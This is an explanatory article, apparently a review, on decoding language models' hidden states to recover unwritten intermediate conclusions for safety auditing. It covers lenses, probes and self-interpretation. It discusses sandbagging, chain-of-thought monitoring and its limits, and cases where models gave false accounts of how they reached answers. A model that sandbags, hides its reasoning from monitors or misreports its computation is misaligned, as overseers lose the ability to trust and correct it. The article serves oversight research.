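# Reading Conclusions a Language Model Reaches but Never Writes: Hidden Intermediate Steps as a Target for Auditing

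## Two-step questions, hidden states and the case for auditing them

Large language models can work out things that they never write. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside these models, has produced several methods for describing a model's internal activity in words, and these methods can sometimes recover a step that appears nowhere in the text. The best-known test case is the two-step question. Given the prompt "The author of The Republic was born in the city of", a model answers "Athens". The natural way to reach that answer is to identify the author as Plato and then recall that he came from Athens, but "Plato" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, give this prompt to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and ask whether the model went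 directly to the city or represented Plato internally without naming him. This matters to people who audit AI systems for safety, because a method that recovers an unwritten intermediate step might also recover a plan that the model hasn't written down.

### From tokens to hidden states

Software first splits a language model's input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every token position, partly using information from earlier positions and partly using associations learned in training. The list at one position and one layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

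*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, treats the running list at each position as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the start, the list encodes little more than which token is at that position. The middle layers then do the main computation. After the last layer, multiplying the list by a fixed matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick its next token.

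Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states consists of 4,096 numbers. Counting one token per word, the eleven words of the Plato prompt produce 352 hidden states, or about 1.4 million numbers, before the model outputs "Athens". These numbers are unlabeled, so reading them requires a decoder, which is any method that turns a hidden state into words or labels that a person can read.

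Information in this arrangement moves only upward through the layers and forward along the text. Pepper and colleagues point out that the network therefore cannot identify Plato until it reaches the token "Republic". A step that depends on another must also happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the network can chain before it must produce a token.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic asked to assess its paper publicly, argues from first principles that we should expect to find intermediate steps in the hidden states. A model computing (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass would naturally compute 7 first, although 7 appears in neither the question nor the result. Layers pass information to one another only through the hidden states, so the 7 must be there in some form.

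Factual recall seems to work in a similar way. In Nanda's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the network combines "this token is Jordan" with "the previous token is Michael" and uses the combination to look up what it has stored about the man. It retrieves both basketball and Chicago before the text mentions sport. Later positions then fetch the part they need. If the Plato prompt follows the same pattern, the author's name should first appear at "Republic", along with a lot of other information about the book. There is therefore probably something to find, though a person might not be able to recognize it.

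A model can also get around the limit on layers by writing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that reasoning models generate an explicit chain of thought, text in which they work through the problem, before they answer. For the Plato question, it might read "Plato wrote The Republic, and Plato came from Athens". Once the model has written "Plato", the name is an input token, and all 32 layers are available again for finding the birthplace. Hard tasks therefore lead models to write out intermediate steps, which is a large part of why Nanda considers chains of thought so useful for monitoring. But when a task is easy enough to do in a single pass, the model doesn't need to write those steps, so it can answer "Athens" without ever writing "Plato".

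### The two-hop question and its bridge

Researchers call the Plato prompt a two-hop question because answering it requires chaining two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) write each fact as a triplet of an entity, a relation and another entity. The Plato question joins (The Republic, author, Plato) to (Plato, birthplace, Athens). If we treat "author" and "birthplace" as functions r₁ and r₂, then r₁(e₁) = e₂ and r₂(e₂) = e₃, so the answer is r₂(r₁(e₁)). The middle entity, e₂, is called the bridge entity. Here it is Plato, whom the prompt describes as "the author of The Republic" but doesn't name.

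*Hopping Too Late* (2024) singles out two positions in such a prompt, the last token of the entity that the question starts from and the last token of the whole prompt. In the Plato prompt, these are "Republic", where the network first has enough information to identify the author, and the final "of", where it has to output a city.

Trivia questions are a useful starting point for this safety problem because the experimenter knows what the middle step should be and can check separately whether the model has the facts. Yang and colleagues built TwoHopFact, a collection of 45,595 two-hop prompts, from the database Wikidata. Pepper and colleagues filtered it for questions where Llama could name the bridge entity when asked directly and could also answer the two-hop question without writing out any reasoning. This left 5,546 questions, 12% of the collection. Their trained decoder produced the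 bridge entity's name at some layer and position for 91% of a sample of 500 of these questions.

The filter removes questions that the model gets wrong for lack of knowledge, but it keeps those that the model gets right without two-step reasoning. Yang and colleagues expect a model to combine many pathways, from shallow matching of words that often occur together to real two-step reasoning. "The Republic" and "Athens" must often appear together in any large body of text, so a network could have learned the pairing directly. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) treats such shortcuts as a basic problem for measuring two-step reasoning, because they let a model answer without recalling and combining the two facts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also leaves open the possibility that the network encodes the combined relation "birthplace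 of the author of" and applies it in one step.

Nanda describes a subtler alternative for a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The network might represent a general "Frenchness" and add "is a capital city" to it, which would give Paris without using France as an intermediate step. Nanda thinks this is unlikely for the cases in Anthropic's paper, but it is easy to imagine for the Plato prompt, where something like "ancient Greek philosophy" plus "city" would give Athens. The same shortcut would give the wrong city for the author of the Nicomachean Ethics, because Aristotle came from Stagira. So a correct "Athens" is, by itself, rather weak evidence that the model identified Plato as an intermediate step.

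### What an audit tries to establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the auditing of leading AI companies as rigorous third-party evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, and verification of their safety and security claims, both based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Much of this concerns the company, but hidden states are relevant to examining the model itself, which researchers usually call an alignment audit. In an alignment audit, auditors try to establish whether a model has aims or tendencies its developers did not intend and, when it has done something strange, why. Access matters a great deal for this work, because someone who can only send prompts and read replies has no hidden states to decode.

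A model's behavior often doesn't show why the model acted as it did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A low score looks much the same whether the model could not do better or was holding back. A chain of thought can help distinguish the two, but only if the model wrote down its reasons.

Written reasoning can omit what led to the answer, and developers now report that they can rely on it less than before. According to the same system card, Astra can accomplish far more without a chain of thought than its predecessors could, and it more often produces empty or nearly empty chains of thought. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring "progressively diminishing" and sees great value in combining it with monitors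 that have direct access to the network's internals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra also stresses the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

In the system card, OpenAI reports finding no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires in innocent-looking text. It infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehavior that needs no chain of thought. In those cases the model does all its work between input and output, as Llama does with the Plato question, but the stakes are higher.

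*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work: the reasoning text must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, it must reflect the actual computation, the monitor must catch harmful behavior in it, and it must add something to watching the model's actions. A decoded hidden state would provide a second source of evidence, even if the model had written nothing. Nanda values it as a complement and backup to reading the chain of thought.

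*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) objects to conflating distinct properties of written reasoning. An accessible reasoning trace may not reflect the model's internal computation, and neither accessibility nor faithfulness guarantees that a monitor can detect the behavior it is looking for. The objection applies equally to hidden states. A decoder's output might be easy to read but have little to do with what the model computed, or it might be accurate but useless for catching misbehavior.

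### The argument in five premises

Getting from an unspoken "Plato" to a usable safety audit takes five premises. Evidence for one of them does little to support the next.

1. The model forms the conclusion internally. Somewhere between "Republic" and "Athens", the network represents Plato. This is false if the model reaches the city by a shortcut, such as a memorized pairing of book and place, because then there is no middle step to find.

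2. A decoder can read it. This fails if the network stores the conclusion in a form that the decoder cannot express, for example a concept that takes several tokens to name when the decoder only ranks single ones. It also fails if the decoder recovers the prompt from the hidden state and works out "Plato" by itself, in which case the name on the auditor's screen was never in the model.

3. The model uses what the decoder reads. Later layers might ignore a bridge entity that earlier layers have correctly retrieved, a disconnect that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work. Plato would then be like the scoreboard in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which tracks a game without affecting it.

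4. What holds for recalled facts holds for richer inferences. An auditor is after conclusions like "this test is staged, so a low score is safer", and the premise is false if networks store such judgements differently from the names of famous people. Nanda supplies a reason to worry: a concept that many parts of the network reuse probably has one consistent representation, whereas a concept that a single circuit writes for a single reader may not share it.

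5. A blank reading, in which the decoder returns nothing relevant, is evidence that nothing was there. This is false if decoders routinely miss conclusions that are present, or if a model has learned to keep them in a form that the decoder does not pick up.

How many of these premises an auditor needs depends on the use. Nanda expects the decoder in Anthropic's paper to be good at generating hypotheses, which requires relatively little, and less good at validating them. If a decoder produces words about deliberate failure while a model takes a test, the auditor has a lead to check by other means, and a false lead mostly wastes time. An auditor who wants to claim that the model failed the test because of a plan needs much more, above all evidence that the third premise holds for that model on that test.

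Clearing a model is even harder. A developer who cites clean readings as a reason to release a model relies on the fifth premise, and Pepper and colleagues warn that methods like theirs give "only partial visibility" into a model's computations. Researchers can use two-hop questions to count how often a decoder misses an intermediate answer they had good reason to expect, such as Plato, but not how often it misses a plan that nobody knew to look for.

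## When a conclusion counts as unverbalized

A conclusion is unverbalized if the model forms it on the way to its output but states it nowhere in that output, including the written reasoning. Counting the conclusions a decoder misses depends on this definition. Anyone can check whether the text states a conclusion, but showing that the model formed it takes a decoder or an experiment on the model's internals. For the Plato question, these two checks together distinguish four cases.

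| Inside the model | In the text | Example output |
|---|---|---|
| Represents Plato | Names Plato | "Plato wrote The Republic, and Plato came from Athens" |
| Represents Plato | Leaves Plato out | "Athens" |
| Represents Plato | Names someone else | "Socrates wrote The Republic, and Socrates came from Athens" |
| Never represents Plato | Gives the answer by a shortcut | "Athens" |

The conclusion "Plato" is unverbalized whether the model leaves it out or writes "Socrates" instead. Writing "Socrates" is worse for an auditor than answering only "Athens", because it gives a false account of how the model reached its answer rather than no account. If the model takes a shortcut to "Athens" without ever concluding "Plato", it has omitted nothing, but its output looks the same as if it had left "Plato" out.

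Very little of what a model computes appears in its text, and most of the rest doesn't matter to an auditor. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation of an output. Changing a step should change the conclusion (causal relevance), the conclusion should come from the reasoning (causal dependence), the reasoning should include every critical cause (completeness), and it should meet the relevant standards of correct reasoning, such as logic (soundness). The conditions don't require a chain to spell out every internal computation. On this view, an omission matters when the missing conclusion helped determine the output.

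Contradictions need not involve concealment either. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that miscalculates the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16, when the other sides are 5 and 12, and then uses the correct length of 13 in its next step without comment. The text contains the right number but no correction, and the model may not have made one. The 5-12-13 triangle is a textbook example, so the model could have recalled the 13 from memory without detecting that 16 was wrong.

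### What a model could report if asked

A model could state some of its unverbalized conclusions if asked, but not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests what distinguishes the two kinds, using the Jacobian lens, a decoder that ranks words by how strongly a hidden state disposes the model to say them now or later. The paper uses the name J-space for the part of a hidden state that a small number of the lens's word directions can reproduce.

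They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the internal representation of the chosen item with that of another. When they made the replacement only within the J-space, the new item reached the model's top five candidate words in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally strong replacement in the rest of the representation. Yet the J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in a typical concept's representation. Most of what the model encodes about a concept therefore contributes almost nothing to the model's ability to name that concept.

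A second experiment complicates the criterion "could report if asked". Sonnet read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked for the next word, it correctly gave an adjective, "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top ten words. When they asked for the part of speech instead, the label appeared at three positions in the same passage and Sonnet answered correctly. So the model used the property both times but named it only when the question required it. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face about this work, describes a similar split in how a model handles the fact that a text is in Spanish: one route supports automatic language processing, another supports explicit report, and an intervention can disrupt only the second.

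Asking a model about an unwritten conclusion can mislead an auditor. A question such as "did you think this test was staged?" may itself prompt the thought, and the answer may be invented. Barez and colleagues discuss a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up the approximate sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. However, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models have at least a limited ability to report their internal states, based on tests that inserted known concepts into the hidden states and asked the models about them. Asking is therefore a quick first check for conclusions a model can report. For the others, an auditor needs a decoder, preferably one that doesn't depend on what the model is disposed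 to say.

### Comparing the decoded bridge with the written one

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared the two checks on two-hop questions in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*. They prompted three small models to reason in exactly two steps and name the bridge entity. For example, a model asked for the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse should write "Justin Bieber" and then "Pattie Mallette".

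To find the bridge inside the model, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on one-hop questions. The probe predicted the first token of the answer from the hidden state at the last token of the question's subject, here "Hailey Bieber". They then applied it to two-hop questions at that position and at the same name in the first written step, and counted the bridge as present if the probe predicted it at either position. They also used a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, and counted the bridge as present if its first token ranked in the top 100 at any layer in either position. They used exact string matching to check whether the model had named the right entity in its text.

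Each question thus gets one yes or no for the hidden states and another for the text. The alignment score treats the internal reading as the truth and the text as a prediction of it, and averages the F1 score (a standard measure that combines precision and recall) for "yes" and for "no":

score = ½ (F1 for bridge present + F1 for bridge absent)

The probe gave these results.

| Model | Inside and in text | Inside only | In text only | Neither | Score |
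|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.2% | 17.5% | 32.0% | 38.4% | 0.467 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.1% | 0.1% | 42.9% | 45.9% | 0.511 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.4% | 0.0% | 54.3% | 29.3% | 0.448 |

The two readings agree on roughly half of the questions. The "inside only" column matters most for auditing, and it should consist mainly of contradictions because the prompt required a named bridge. For example, when asked which stock exchange lists the developer of the game Plane Crazy, Llama wrote that PopCap Games had developed it and answered NASDAQ, but the probe found the right developer, InnerWorkings. Llama did not write 59% of the bridges that the probe found in it, while Qwen and Gemma wrote nearly all of theirs. On this evidence, contradicting a bridge that the probe finds is particular to Llama rather than general across models.

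The "in text only" column is much larger. Hong and colleagues suggest that in these cases the model took a shortcut to the answer and never recalled the bridge internally. That can't be quite right when the model wrote the correct bridge. To write "Justin" after "The spouse of Hailey Bieber is", a network has to give that token a high score at "is", so some hidden state encodes the name by then. Either the probe missed the bridge or the network retrieved it slightly after the point where the probe was applied. The column also includes some wrong bridges that the probe couldn't find.

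The tuned lens and the probe agreed on 86–92% of questions, but mostly because neither detected a bridge. The probe detected one in only 11–21% of the questions in that comparison, and both tools were applied at the same two places. Pepper and colleagues searched every layer and position and found the bridge in 91% of cases, counting only questions that Llama could answer. The models here answered only 20–33% of questions correctly, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough that a "neither" result shouldn't be taken to mean that the bridge never formed.

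Hong and colleagues then trained the models to make the text match the probe, and most versions also rewarded correct answers. The most effective method for two-hop questions sampled many responses, kept those in which the text matched the probe, and fine-tuned the model on them. It raised the score by 0.12 to 0.24 with almost no loss of accuracy. In one case, Llama now wrote "InnerWorkings" after training, as an auditor would hope. In Qwen, however, the main change was that 21% of questions moved from "in text only" to "neither", because the model stopped writing bridges that the probe could not find. If the probe had missed bridges that were there, the training taught Qwen to leave out true statements.

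The internal computation seems to have changed little. Among the questions where alignment improved, replacing the bridge's hidden state with another entity's changed the output in 61% of cases before training and 65% after, so the training mostly affected the models' reports.

### Conclusions that the model hints at or writes too late

Exact string matching can check whether a text states a conclusion when the conclusion is the name of a company or celebrity. For most other conclusions, someone has to judge whether the text states them. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) studied multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors a certain option. When the hint changed a model's answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought from three small models did not mention the hint.

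They argue that many of these chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. To test this, they took the chain c′ that a model wrote under the hint and placed it after the original question x, without the hint. The hint's indirect effect is the average of p(x, c′) − p(x, c), where p is the probability of the hinted answer and c is the chain the model writes without the hint. Under the professor hint, this effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three datasets, so the unmentioned hint influenced the answer through the text the models wrote.

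A workable rule is to count a conclusion as stated if someone who sees only the text could identify it. "The philosopher who taught Aristotle" counts as stating "Plato", because the description identifies him. If a professor's hint only makes a chain of thought lean toward option B, the hint's source is unstated, because nobody could infer the professor from the text. The rule is hard to apply. Zaman and Srivastava used another language model to judge whether a chain mentioned the hint, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%, so most of the mentions it reported weren't real and it missed most of the real ones. Their findings still held when they kept only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

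They also found that the same model may mention a hint in one sample and omit it in the next. For Gemma-3-4B, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled chains mentioned the professor was close to 90%. When the hint was a mark beside an option or a piece of metadata, drawing more samples barely raised the chance of a mention in these small models. "Unverbalized" therefore describes a particular output, and an auditor should probably resample before using a decoder.

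Whether a conclusion counts as unverbalized also depends on which part of the output the auditor reads. In a similar test by Hong and colleagues, Qwen3-8B wrote a long reasoning trace before its answer. When the probe indicated that a hint had driven the answer, the model acknowledged the hint somewhere in its full output over 90% of the time, but in its final answer only 24–41% of the time. A user who sees only the final answer would wrongly conclude that the model never acknowledged most of these hints.

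A similar problem arises when a model states the bridge only after answering. Suppose it replies "Athens. Plato wrote The Republic." The model could have looked up the second fact separately, without having used it to find the city. Haiku's account of its addition shows how wrong such explanations can be. For an audit, the sensible cutoff is the moment the model answers or acts. Anything it writes later about the conclusion is a claim that needs checking.

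A conclusion can also stay unverbalized for a while before the model writes it. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to estimate, after each step of a chain of thought, whether a model had settled on the correct answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two matched on 61.9% of steps on average. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the internal estimate had already stabilized, but the model kept writing what looked like deliberation.

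Their method requires knowing the right answer in advance, and finding an answer in the hidden states doesn't mean the model has decided on it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns against inferring a model's computation from a probe trained on a single target, and distinguishes signals of the final answer from signals of what the model is about to write. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a probe on arithmetic problems could read an intermediate value 64% of the time before the model had written any reasoning. Further tests found no sign that the model had computed the value by then or that its later reasoning used it, though one of them, a swap of hidden states, was inconclusive at the relevant positions. "Formed" is therefore a matter of degree, and a probe that succeeds on about two-thirds of prompts does not show that the model has reached a conclusion.

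### Written steps that the answer did not depend on

In the opposite case, the model writes out a step in full but reaches its answer some other way. The written step counts as verbalized, but the process that produced the answer does not. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) argues that the prompt should influence the answer through the written reasoning, and that a chain that merely correlates with the answer may be a rationalization.

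The most direct test is to alter the written text and see whether the answer changes. When Li and colleagues replaced the text of steps that came after the model had settled on an answer, final accuracy changed by only −0.002. Hong and colleagues had models multiply two-digit numbers by long multiplication and changed one of the written partial products to see whether the sum changed to match. Qwen3-8B's sum matched the altered numbers in 66% of problems. The larger Qwen3-14B was more accurate, but its sum matched in only 46%. In 40% of problems, Qwen3-14B wrote arithmetically consistent working but apparently recalled the product directly.

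Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, look for the same dependence inside the model, with a measure they call the Chain-of-Thought Mediation Index. They run a model on a prompt that contains reasoning and on one that does not. At one layer, they overwrite the hidden states at the reasoning tokens with those from the run without reasoning, and record how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls. Call this drop D₁. They then do the same at an equal number of randomly chosen other tokens, which gives a control drop D₂. The index for that layer is

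CMI = max(0, D₁ − D₂) / (D₁ + D₂)

Drops of 0.6 and 0.2, for instance, give an index of 0.5. The index is zero when both drops are negligible, and a minimum value for the denominator keeps tiny numbers from inflating it. An index of 1 means that only the reasoning tokens mattered. The bypass score is 1 − CMI.

On 20 yes-or-no questions, the average index across layers was 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct, 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4 and zero for Qwen3-4B. For DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model, it ranged from zero to 0.868 on 20 grade-school math problems. The paper concludes that models often produce fluent reasoning without relying on it, and that training for reasoning matters more than size.

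The experiments don't support this very well. For the yes-or-no questions, the models wrote neither the "reasoning" nor the final answer. Both were in the prompt, and the reasoning consisted of facts and sub-questions from the dataset. On a third dataset, TruthfulQA, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues report almost total bypass, but the prompt they describe has no reasoning to bypass between "Let's think step by step" and the answer. They also acknowledge that a low index at a late layer may only mean that the model had already copied what it needed from the reasoning tokens to other positions. The index defines well what an auditor would like to measure, but these results are little evidence of how models treat their own chains of thought.

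Agreement between text and hidden states apparently can't replace such tests. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares how much a chain of thought shares concepts with the model's internals and how much the chain affects the answer. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between these two measures ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 on four datasets. Finding "Plato" in both the text and the hidden states is therefore weak evidence that the answer depended on the sentence about Plato.

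### Reasoning without any reasoning text

Researchers can also show, without decoding anything, that a model reasons silently. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) define invisible reasoning as computation that affects the output but leaves no interpretable trace in the tokens. They add filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it carries no information about any of them, but it gives the model more token positions at which to compute.

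They look for three signs:

1. Accuracy improves with filler.
2. The improvement depends on which filler they use.
3. Different models do best with different fillers.

The second and third signs suggest that the benefit comes from how a particular model represents the tokens and not from their meaning.

The tests covered 13 models, all older than today's leading ones, on arithmetic and four-digit multiplication with written reasoning switched off. Many models did better with filler. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 10 or 11 percentage points on both tasks, while others, such as GLM-5, showed no reliable gain. The scores without filler are at least as informative. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of the multiplications right with neither written reasoning nor filler. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the products, and it is hard to see how it could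 calculate them without intermediate values that it never wrote.

The gains from filler tokens are harder to interpret. In one experiment with Qwen3-235B, the improvement persisted even when the filler tokens had no access to the question, so it can't have come from computation about the question at those tokens. Baherwani and colleagues accept that other mechanisms contribute to the gains in some settings.

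A rise in accuracy also doesn't identify the particular conclusion a model reached, which is what an auditor wants to know. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tries to identify such conclusions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. It extracts the hidden states at every layer and filler position, lists the 50 strongest decoded tokens, and has another language model guess the intermediate value from this noisy list. The procedure needs no labeled examples, so an auditor could run it without knowing in advance what the model had worked out.

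## Reading a bridge entity from hidden states

A decoder has to turn thousands of unlabeled numbers into something like "Plato". Several methods return single words or short labels, and each tends to fail in its own way.

### Lenses

A lens scores every token in the model's vocabulary against a hidden state and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The simplest one, the logit lens, reuses the model's own last step. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post about OpenAI's GPT-2. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it from the way layers work. Each layer adds an update F to the hidden state h:

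hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

The final state is therefore hₗ plus every later update. To get its token scores, the model normalizes that sum and multiplies it by a fixed matrix W. The logit lens leaves out the later updates:

logit lens(hₗ) = W · norm(hₗ)

For Llama this gives 128,256 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. If "Plato" ranks near the top for the hidden state at "Republic" in layer 20, the lens has recovered the bridge entity.

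This assumes that layer 20 stores information in the same form as the last layer, which often isn't true. In two of the models that Belrose and colleagues tested, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. Their solution, the tuned lens, first translates the hidden state with a matrix A and a vector b, which it learns separately for each layer:

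tuned lens(hₗ) = W · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Training adjusts A and b until the lens's token probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. The tuned lens predicts the model's output much better than the logit lens does.

The tuned lens is a problem for an auditor because it is trained to match the model's eventual output, not to show what the hidden state contains now. Suppose a middle layer at the final "of" holds "Plato" together with a request for a city. The training loss is lower if the lens translates this combination into "Athens" than if it leaves "Plato" on top, so the lens tends to skip ahead to the answer.

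*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example of this in a question with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward (on a scale of 0 to 100), while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix A had almost no effect, and its advantage over the logit lens came from b. Since b is the same for every input, we can't learn anything about a particular hidden state from good predictions at those depths.

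The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from what a hidden state causes. Imagine nudging one of its numbers slightly and recording how every number in the final layer changes, at that position and at later ones. The table of all these rates of change is called a Jacobian. The J-lens averages it over starting positions t, over positions t′ at or after t, and over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each:

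Jₗ = E[ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t) ]

It then reads a hidden state with

J-lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

E is the average, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If Jₗ is the identity matrix, which leaves a hidden state unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

The averaging separates the output a hidden state generally makes more likely from the output it leads to in one prompt. In the Plato prompt, nudging the state toward Plato should raise the score of "Athens", because the rest of the network is computing the name of a city. In most other texts, the same nudge should raise the score of "Plato" more than that of "Athens". On the Mars question, the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah".

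Why the J-lens beats a trained translation is not fully settled. Nanda argues that regression predicts the model's final representation from its current one, and so picks up concepts that later layers have yet to compute, while the J-lens avoids this by measuring only the effects of tiny changes to the current state. But Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove that if hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear regression onto the average final state from that position onward. Under that assumption, the two methods would not differ in the way Nanda describes.

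Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real hidden states are far from Gaussian. The distinction may therefore survive. The two lenses also have different targets. The tuned lens fits the output at one position, while the J-lens includes later positions too. Nanda reads Anthropic's tests as showing that including later positions matters most, because versions of the J-lens limited to the current position only slightly outperformed the logit lens.

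Ostrow and colleagues also warn that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians averaged. They show that averaging favors directions whose effects are large, steady across later positions and similar across contexts. A conclusion that the network uses differently in every context could therefore produce only a faint J-lens reading, however important it was.

### How the lenses compare

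An appendix to the J-lens paper compares the three lenses on six sets of prompts: multi-hop questions, association, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos. For each prompt, the researchers knew which intermediate concept the model should compute. They chose concepts that were single tokens and picked the position at which to look for them. A lens recovered a concept "at k" if it ranked that concept among its top k tokens at any layer. The researchers plotted the share of recovered concepts against log k and measured the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranked the right concept first would score 1.

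The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions and association, but substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets, the researchers took readings at a period or a line break, where the next token has little to do with the concept.

The lenses ranked in the opposite order at predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worst at most depths. The paper treats this as an advantage, and for an auditor it probably is. On multi-hop questions, removing a J-lens direction from the hidden states also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding tuned-lens or logit-lens direction, so the J-lens seems to find directions closer to the ones the network uses.

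Outside evidence is less consistent. Nanda's team built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from only 25 prompts. They reproduced the multilingual and typo results but not the poetry and arithmetic ones. Nanda says the cause may be experimenter error or a weaker model. The small number of prompts was probably not the cause, since Anthropic's J-lens beat both other lenses even when built from as few as ten.

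*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that J-lens readings are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, and noisy before that. It also notes that all three lenses are limited to ranking single tokens. A name that the vocabulary splits into several tokens can therefore appear only as a fragment.

The comparison shows which lens is most likely to rank a known concept highly. The score has no penalty for the other words on the list, so it doesn't measure how often a highly ranked word is wrong.

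### Linear probes and self-interpretation

A linear probe learns one set of weights for each possible label. For each label, it multiplies each number in the hidden state by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. It then picks the label with the highest total. A probe can detect properties that have no single-token name, but somebody has to choose the labels and collect examples first. The probe can also learn a signal that merely accompanies the property. If nearly all the training examples about Plato mention Athens, the probe may detect Athens instead of Plato.

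Pepper and colleagues trained a more flexible probe for each layer. It maps the hidden state to a point in the space of a text-embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. The probe's reading is the entity nearest that point. This allows many more labels than a probe that chooses among a few classes, but the labels still come from a fixed list.

The main method in their paper, self-interpretation, needs no list. It works like this:

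1. Take a hidden state from the model, such as the one at "Republic" in layer 20, and scale it to a standard length.
2. Write a prompt that asks the same model for the meaning of a placeholder, and begin the reply with "The meaning of", the placeholder, "is" and an opening quotation mark.
3. Replace the numbers that normally represent the placeholder at the model's input with a transformed version f(h) of the hidden state.
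4. Let the model complete the sentence until it closes the quotation.

An earlier, untrained version of this method, SelfIE, only multiplies the hidden state by a number α: f(h) = αh. The right α differs from one hidden state to another, and the model still writes a fluent description when α is wrong. In one example, the hidden direction represented event handlers in computer code, but SelfIE described it as a small hill at one value of α and as a formal meeting at another.

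Pepper and colleagues add a vector b and learn both quantities from examples:

f(h) = αh + b

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this adapter has only 4,097 learned numbers, and the model stays unchanged. Each training input is Llama's hidden state at layer 19 for a prompt of the form "Tell me about [topic]", minus the average over all 49,637 Wikipedia topics used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote several short descriptions of each topic, and training adjusted α and b to make those descriptions more likely.

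In Pepper and colleagues' tests of different adapter designs, b accounted for about 85% of the improvement over the untrained method. Since b doesn't depend on the hidden state, it can only influence what kind of description the model writes. To show this, they fed the adapter a hidden state of all zeros, and the model wrote "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". Further samples tended to describe other Russian subjects, such as Turgenev and Soviet filmmakers. An auditor reading one of these descriptions could not tell that it came from an empty hidden state.

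### The 500-question experiment

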